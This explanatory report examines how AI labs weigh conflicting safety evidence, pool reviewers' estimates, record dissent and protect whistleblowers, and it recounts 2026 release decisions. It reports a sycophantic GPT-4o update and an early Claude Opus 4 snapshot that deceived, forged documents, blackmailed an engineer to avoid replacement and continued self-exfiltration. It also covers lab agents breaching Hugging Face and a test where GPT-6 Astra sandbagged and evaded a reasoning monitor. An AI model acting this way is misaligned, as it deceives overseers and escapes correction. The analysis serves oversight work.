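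If both results survive these checks, reviewers have to consider what each test can show. Anthropic estimates that the complex part of the compiler task would take a person about 40 hours. Failing this test would show that the model falls short of an entry-level researcher, despite good results on the other tests, only if every entry-level researcher had to be able to do such work. Anthropic did not argue that they must, and plenty of good researchers have never written a compiler. It concluded that the model had become too capable for most of the automated tests to be useful, and that it would probably stop using them.

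The biology results also conflicted. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the automated tests, but was slightly less helpful to experts in a trial. The trial deserves more weight because it is closer to the feared use than the automated tests are, but such a small difference could easily be chance. Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below its higher biological threshold because the model's help still led to critical errors in the experts' plans. The company admitted that this finding was less clear than it would like.

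OpenAI's framework allows but does not require its Safety Advisory Group to order a more thorough study when automated tests conflict. For AI research, Anthropic asked its own staff for their opinions.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In November 2025, Anthropic used a survey of 18 employees to help judge Claude Opus 4.5. All were among the heaviest users of the model in the company's coding tool, and Anthropic reports that none believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

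For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff and deliberately included people who were not heavy users. Heavy users may concentrate on work that is unusually easy to automate, which would distort their view of research as a whole, but people who have hardly used a model can't say much about its limits. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and hoped to survey a wider range of staff in future.

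The main question was whether the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and the other two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five participants who had given the more worrying answers. Several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card's summary therefore reports that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

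That figure was not quite right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report accordingly.

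The choice of whom to contact matters more than the one missing answer. METR points out that Anthropic selectively followed up with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Such a check can only lower the number of people who say yes. If all five misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, the question was evidently hard to answer, and some of the other eleven may have wrongly said no. METR also thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

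The survey may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs on ruling the threshold "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would therefore have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at one in a thousand.

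A survey this small would leave a lot of doubt even if it were conducted perfectly. If the 16 were a random sample and all said no, up to 17 per cent of the technical staff could still think otherwise (at the 95 per cent confidence level).

Anthropic could fix most of this by having an interviewer who does not know people's original answers ask everyone the same follow-up questions. Sixteen half-hour interviews would take one interviewer only about a day. METR also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and either a "very unlikely" option or a free choice of percentage.

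The follow-up probably didn't change the finding. Anthropic had set no number of yes answers in advance, but it expected a model at the threshold to get many from most or all parts of its research, so five out of 16 would probably have fallen short. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and months of public use, and considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. thezvi also thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections, but wrote that "the system for that has broken down". The unadjusted answers would have supported the same decision and given readers a better idea of how far the staff disagreed.

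Anthropic's best response to the disagreement was to reduce how much depended on resolving it. It wrote a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it had placed the model below the threshold, and the model already had the security the threshold required. Taking such precautions anyway is a good default when they add little burden, but it would be harder to accept if crossing the threshold meant halting development.

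Anthropic has acknowledged how subjective such assessments are, but it still relied mainly on its staff's impressions for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Turning five estimates into one number

Suppose a lab follows METR's suggestion and asks five reviewers to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They answer 2, 2, 5, 10 and 60 per cent. The lab's rule is to add safeguards if the chance is above 10 per cent. Whether the rule requires safeguards here depends on how the lab combines the five answers.

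| Method | Result | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.8% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.6% | No |
| Vote on whether the model has probably crossed | 4 to 1 against | Not applicable |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the lab first turns each percentage into odds, so 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. It multiplies the five figures together and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.082. It then divides 0.082 by 1.082 to turn the result back into a probability.

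A vote is the worst choice here because it shows only whether reviewers think the model has probably crossed the threshold. Acting at a 10 per cent chance makes sense for a lab that believes missing a real danger is about nine times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly. If four reviewers vote that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, the lab still doesn't know whether they put the chance above or below 10 per cent.

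Using the median prevents one eccentric reviewer from skewing the result, but it also discards whatever that reviewer knows. If the fifth reviewer raised their estimate from 60 to 99 per cent, the median would still be 5 per cent. The mean gives that reviewer a lot of influence, since it would stay above 10 per cent until they lowered their estimate to 31 per cent.

With the geometric mean of odds, the reviewers who are most confident there is no danger have the most influence. If one of the two who answered 2 per cent said 0.01 per cent instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 15.8 to 15.4 per cent, but the geometric result would fall from 7.6 to 2.7 per cent. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. A lab using this method for dangerous abilities should therefore set a minimum answer, such as 1 per cent, unless it wants any one reviewer to be able to override everyone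 else's concern.

Unlike the mean, the geometric method gives the same result whether the lab combines the reviewers' estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the reviewers all agree that a new test result doubles the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. If each reviewer updates and the lab then takes the mean, it gets 22.1 per cent. If the lab takes the mean first and then updates that figure, it gets 27.3 per cent. The geometric method gives 14.1 per cent either way. This matters to a lab that keeps testing a model for months, because its estimate shouldn't depend on whether the reviewers met before or after the last test.

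None of these methods accounts for why the fifth reviewer said 60 per cent. They may have read a transcript that the others missed, in which case the lab should show it to everyone and ask again. Or they may have interpreted the threshold more loosely, as some of Anthropic's employees apparently did, in which case the lab has averaged answers to two different questions. Pooling makes sense only once the reviewers have seen the same evidence and agreed on the question.

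The lab should also choose its method before it sees the numbers. Otherwise, with these five answers, an executive could defend the median as robust to justify releasing the model, or the mean as cautious to justify delaying it. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a method. When SAG needs a final decision, its chair makes it, and so has to pool the answers informally, probably without noticing which method they are using.

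### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

Voting causes another problem when a conclusion depends on more than one premise. Suppose three reviewers agree that a release would be too dangerous if the model gives novices substantial help with a weapon and its safeguards would fail to stop them. They vote as follows.

| | Does the model give substantial help? | Would the safeguards fail? | Is the release too dangerous? |
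|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer is consistent, the majority views contradict one another. Most reviewers believe that the model gives substantial help, and most believe that the safeguards would fail, but most reject the conclusion that follows from these two beliefs. Legal scholars and philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma.

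The outcome therefore depends on what the chair asks the group to vote on. OpenAI has SAG judge a model's abilities first and then its safeguards. If SAG voted at each stage, it would find that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were inadequate, so it would have to advise against a release that two of its three members consider safe. If it voted only on the release, it would recommend going ahead, but without a set of reasons that most of its members accept.

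Voting on the premises is more cautious in this example, but it can also be far less cautious. In a safety case, every supporting claim may have to be true for the model to be judged safe. If there are eight claims and each of eight reviewers rejects a different one, every claim passes by seven votes to one, yet all eight reviewers think the case as a whole fails. A lab that approved the claims one at a time would release a model that none of its reviewers believed to be safe.

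Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment also had eight claims. The company collects written comments on its Risk Reports instead of votes, but it could make a similar mistake. If each critic attacks a different claim, the company may see eight complaints, each from one person, and dismiss them separately. The simplest protection is to ask every reviewer about the overall conclusion as well as the individual claims.

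Asking reviewers for probabilities reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose each yes in the table means 90 per cent and each no means 10 per cent, and the reviewers treat the two premises as independent. Reviewer A then gives the conclusion 81 per cent, while B and C each give it 9 per cent, for a mean of 33 per cent. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each premise first gives 63 per cent for both premises, and multiplying these averages gives 40 per cent. A lab that acts when the probability reaches one in three would still reach different decisions with the two methods.

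### Whether anyone has to record a minority view

When five estimates are combined into one recommendation, the decision-maker may never learn that one evaluator estimated 60 per cent. The obvious remedy is to record the minority view and pass it on with the recommendation.

OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, but its April 2025 framework doesn't require a record of how many members disagreed or why. SAG could therefore explain a four-to-one recommendation by giving only the majority's reasons.

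When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an internal team called Alignment Stress Testing independently criticised the testers' report, and both the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The team then gave feedback on the final version. Because the team's job is to find fault, it can object without seeming disloyal, and the decision-makers receive its objections in its own words.

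Under Anthropic's current policy, employees' written comments on a draft Risk Report reach the executives and the board, but a director may be unable to tell whether a critic of the draft still disagrees with the final version. Anthropic could solve this by asking each reviewer, once the report is final, whether they agree with the overall rating.

A lab might worry that recorded dissents would leak or become evidence in a lawsuit, and that reviewers would be more guarded as a result. These are real risks, but they apply equally to the reasoning that OpenAI already promises to record. A record of dissents would also let the company check later whose warnings had been justified. If the reviewer who said 60 per cent had been right about the last three models, the chair would have good reason to give that reviewer's view more weight than a formula would.

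### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a different kind of conflict in April 2025, several model generations ago. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

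According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests of a new model version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each model before its release, were less sure. Some thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

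The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting favourable results from the automated tests and the A/B test outweigh its testers' judgement. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so good automated scores were not evidence that the model was free of it. The A/B test measured what users liked, and the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the A/B test even if it was sycophantic. The testers' impressions were the only evidence about sycophancy that did not depend on user approval.

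A lab doesn't have to cancel a release whenever someone feels uneasy. Experienced testers may feel that something is off about many models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI published no figures on how often their unease had been justified. But the company could have delayed the launch for a few days to write a simple test for sycophancy and ask the uneasy testers for examples, since its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

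Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to require formal approval of a model's behaviour for every launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and contradicted the A/B test. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and give feedback directly. OpenAI didn't specify how much concern would be enough to block a launch, or whose concern would count.

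These promises are separate from the framework for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI had revised ten days before the update. That framework doesn't cover most minor updates, so SAG probably never had to consider this one. OpenAI's most formal procedure for weighing conflicting evidence therefore didn't apply to an update that reached ChatGPT's users.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

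In the spring of 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes lied again when asked about its actions. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming, and judged that these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

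Anthropic published this advice in the system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported it the day after the model's release. Anthropic accepted most of the findings, which resembled what its own staff had seen, and called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. But it attributed the results largely to a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests, which was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt (the text a developer uses to set up a model) far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary system prompt. Anthropic also thought artificial details in the tests, such as toy company names, made the absolute level of risk uncertain.

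Anthropic then worked on the fault and released a later version of the model, not the snapshot that Apollo had warned about. The two organisations may therefore never have disagreed about the final model, but nobody had run Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic believed that the final version behaved roughly like other deployed models, based mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit.

Apollo's assessment is hard to compare with Anthropic's later one because both the model and the tests had changed. If the second assessment was more reassuring, the model might have improved, or the new tests might have been less likely to provoke the behaviour. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the changed model would have separated the two explanations.

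The rest of the system card gave some reason to want that check. Anthropic found that once Claude Opus 4 believed it was already copying itself out of the company's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic had added measures against this only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. In another invented scenario, where the model could accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer, it chose blackmail more often than earlier models did. Anthropic regarded these situations as extreme and trusted its security to prevent a real escape, but the final model still did worse than its predecessors on at least one test of this kind.

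In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice and not hire it again for the final model. The contributor praised the system card overall and thought companies that neither admit nor address such risks were far worse.

An outside adviser has no veto under OpenAI's framework either, since SAG considers an independent expert's opinion as only one part of the evidence. A lab could reasonably refuse to be bound by every outside recommendation, since an evaluator who sees one early snapshot may know little about the final product. The lab could instead give an evaluator who advises against deployment a contractual right to repeat its tests on the version the lab intends to release.

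## How employees can object, and how they are protected

An employee may still disagree after a company has decided to release a model. Suppose a biologist helped test a model that the company then placed below its threshold for biological weapons, and she believes it belongs above. Her colleagues may have skipped elicitation that the safety framework requires, or they may have followed every rule but given less weight than she would to a trial with experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for reporting breaches of procedure, such as skipped elicitation. A disputed judgement is harder to challenge, because the company can reply that the right people considered the evidence and disagreed with her.

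### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy by name or anonymously. Staff must be able to choose who receives the report, and the options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, protect the person who reported it and keep a record of its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may notify the public.

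Anthropic sets out the details in a separate document, which AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has examined. Employees can report anonymously through a tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators can too. The document covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote.

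The rule about the board member matters because the RSO approves Risk Reports and relevant deployment decisions, so a complaint that a release broke the policy will often be a complaint about the RSO. The chief executive also approves Risk Reports, but the policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive. It also doesn't require the board member to come from outside management, or require Anthropic to share the quarterly updates with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

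An employee with a small doubt may prefer to ask about it informally, for example in an internal chat channel, because that is quicker and less intimidating than filing a report. However, the scaling policy doesn't specify whether such a question counts as a report, so the board may never hear of it.

The channel is much less useful for a disputed judgement. A rating of "low" doesn't break a rule just because the biologist would have rated the risk "medium". She might achieve more by criticising the draft of the next Risk Report, if Anthropic asks for her comments.

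### OpenAI's two procedures

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued in January has one procedure for misconduct and another for what it calls AI Safety Concerns.

OpenAI may formally investigate reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It normally updates the person who complained within 30 days. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may contact them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has since retaliated against them.

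If someone at OpenAI escalates a safety concern, the Compliance team discusses it with experts on the subject and decides whether to take it further. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

It is unclear which procedure would apply to the skipped elicitation. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported breach. But the concerns policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern, and counts a violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional. So the biologist's complaint would seem to get a formal investigation if her colleagues skipped the work on purpose, but perhaps only a review if they forgot. She may not know which it was, and the model's score could be too low either way. A better test would be whether the breach could have changed the finding.

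OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns leaves room for disputed judgements, which is an advantage over Anthropic's channel. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, not whether they decided correctly. The biologist therefore has a strong case if SAG never saw the expert trial, but if SAG saw it and was unimpressed, Compliance will probably tell her that the review is over.

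OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, but employees who weren't part of the discussion can't easily judge the reasoning, even with the summary OpenAI offers them.

### The limits of anonymity

OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, since April 2024, according to the statement OpenAI (2026) published with its revised policy. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify the sender. Staff can answer follow-up questions anonymously through the service.

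The details of a report can still identify its author. If only four people knew that the elicitation was missing, a manager who reads the complaint has at least a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if only one of the four had objected before. The biologist could leave out the details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. So she needs protection from retaliation even if she doesn't sign her name.

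### What former employees may say

An employee who can't get a concern addressed inside the company may leave and speak publicly. In the spring of 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), according to a Vox report recounted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

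AIWI reports that OpenAI then removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also removed the clauses from its standard agreements, and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

The dispute also led to a formal complaint. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in July 2024. They asked it to examine whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking out about the risks of its technology. AIWI knows of no public statement on whether the regulator took any direct action.

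Anthropic now promises in its scaling policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It may still use such terms for other subjects, but the terms cannot forbid anyone from disclosing that they exist.

Employees must also still keep company information confidential. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The biologist could leave and say publicly that the finding was too optimistic, but she probably could not publish the trial results that convinced her, so readers would have to decide whether to believe her or the company.

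### Protection in law

A company's promise not to retaliate protects employees less than a legal right does. AIWI says that internal policies don't usually give employees enforceable rights, and that American technology companies can generally dismiss staff at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had complained internally accounted for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that complaining internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't establish that, because most whistleblowers may start by telling their employer. If 95 per cent did, internal complainants would be slightly underrepresented in the cases. But the figure does show that keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't always prevent retaliation.

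The table compares two laws in force with the main proposal in the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force, with an extension to breaches of the EU's AI Act scheduled for August 2026 | A bill, still pending in November 2026 |
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
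| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers | Breaches of EU law within the directive's scope | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI-related law, or a poor response to a specific danger |

SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters had hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. The biologist should qualify, since testing for catastrophic risks is her job. An engineer on another team who happens to notice that a biology filter is off might not. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer, but only for reporting what they reasonably believe is illegal.

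That condition was a central complaint of "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They argued that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping a promised test can now break the law as well as company policy.

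However, the employee has to check which document the company violated. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI also has a separate document. If the skipped elicitation appears only in the voluntary policy, the company may have broken a promise to the public without violating SB 53. The distinction also affects OpenAI's internal procedure, which treats a breach of AI safety law as misconduct even if it was unintentional.

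SB 53 can also protect someone who disputes a judgement. The biologist doesn't have to prove that she is right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger. A well-founded belief that the model will help novices make a pandemic virus would probably be enough, while a disagreement about whether to call a risk "low" or "medium" would hardly be. She could report her concern to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. OpenAI tells staff that they may use the Attorney General's hotline for such reports without notifying the company first.

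The law does not extend this protection to employees who go to the press, but EU law sometimes protects them. OpenAI's appendix for European staff lists the circumstances in which EU law may do so: the employer or the authorities failed to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

The legal duties matter especially at Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google's and Meta's published codes of conduct are general. Both codes give staff ways to report misconduct, from bribery to harassment, and forbid retaliation, but they reveal little about how either company would handle a complaint about a capability finding. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its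 officers and directors each quarter. Google DeepMind's staff in London depend mainly on British whistleblower law instead.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. The bill would give people six years to bring a claim. A letter from 22 groups supports it (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley). Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November.

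The bill would be more useful than SB 53 to contractors, and perhaps to people who dispute a judgement, because it covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill already has Democratic sponsors, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances.

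Even a good law is hard to use when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing alone doesn't show who is right. SB 53 helps employees in such disputes by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law may not cover child safety concerns unless they involve a catastrophic risk.

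### No public count of complaints

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many safety complaints it has received, how many it confirmed or what it changed as a result. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to tell the public about a breach, even a serious and confirmed one.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these channels work. If a lab has received no reports, its staff may be following the framework, or they may be afraid to report problems or unaware that they can. A large number of reports could mean that breaches are frequent or that staff trust the process. Outsiders would learn more from the share of reports the lab confirmed, how long it took to confirm them, and how many of the people who gave their names still worked there a year later.

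Outsiders can allege breaches too, but usually only when the evidence is in public documents. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. If an employee had made the same complaint through the Integrity Line, the public would probably not know about it or how Compliance had responded.

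SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised totals of reports from covered employees every year from 2027. Those totals will probably exclude complaints that never leave the company. The labs could publish their own yearly figures without identifying anyone, at least once they have more than a handful of cases.

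## Three release decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

### The cyber finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to a finding of Critical on 1 September. It published most of its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September.

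Some of the evidence comes from automated tests such as ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects this score is too high because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one from 2024.

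OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account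 within 12 hours.

Irregular, an AI security lab, tested Astra separately and got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI describes only two such targets in its expert tests. It doesn't say how many count as "many" or how it reconciled its own results with Irregular's. A strict reader could have concluded that the evidence fell short. OpenAI made the more cautious choice, which was sensible because a model that can break into a current browser in under two days can probably do the same to other well-protected software.

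### Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework requires a halt for a model at the Critical level.

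Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was also on hold. The company had already paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Safety lead Mia Glaese described the company as "very far from everything running back to normal" in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

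OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in a post that contains the closest thing to a Critical standard it has published. The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain seriously harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI attached no measure of success to these goals, such as how long the safeguards must withstand red-teaming or what share of harmful actions a monitor must catch.

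Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from 1 September, OpenAI can argue that it complied, because it described the necessary safeguards in the same post as the finding. The framework requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it, so OpenAI may have a more exact standard that it has not published.

If the rule applied from 7 August, it required a halt, but OpenAI made only a selective pause. OpenAI did not announce in these posts that it had waived or amended the rule. The earlier date fits the rule's purpose better, because developing a Critical model is just as dangerous when the company is still unsure whether the model is Critical. The selective pause may have removed most of that danger, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published a list of the work that continued.

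### Findings in biology and AI research

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with its own indicative threshold. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
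| Virology problems, some with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and only two without it. The difference was the multiple-choice test, where the adjustment added 16 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished procedures may have become too easy, and is considering retiring both. The exact number of thresholds exceeded mattered little in this case, because the company already had High safeguards for biology and only had to keep them.

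A finding of Critical in biology would have had much larger consequences. OpenAI looked for signs of Critical ability with four tests of biological design, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest when predicting how well altered versions of a virus shell would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

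OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It set the three new ones partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If it had set the first threshold at 0.52 instead of 0.60, one of the four tests would have triggered an alarm, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have had to decide how much that mattered.

OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI research. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78 per cent) from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI reports that this score is below its indicative threshold but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so readers can't tell from the text how close Astra came.

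Low scores are reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. To test whether it could check this, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid its deliberate underperformance.

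Astra did this under instruction, and OpenAI reports no case of Astra deliberately failing a capability test without being told to. Still, the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI research both depend on low scores, so they are less certain than the cyber finding, which depends on attacks that worked.

### The safeguards OpenAI counted

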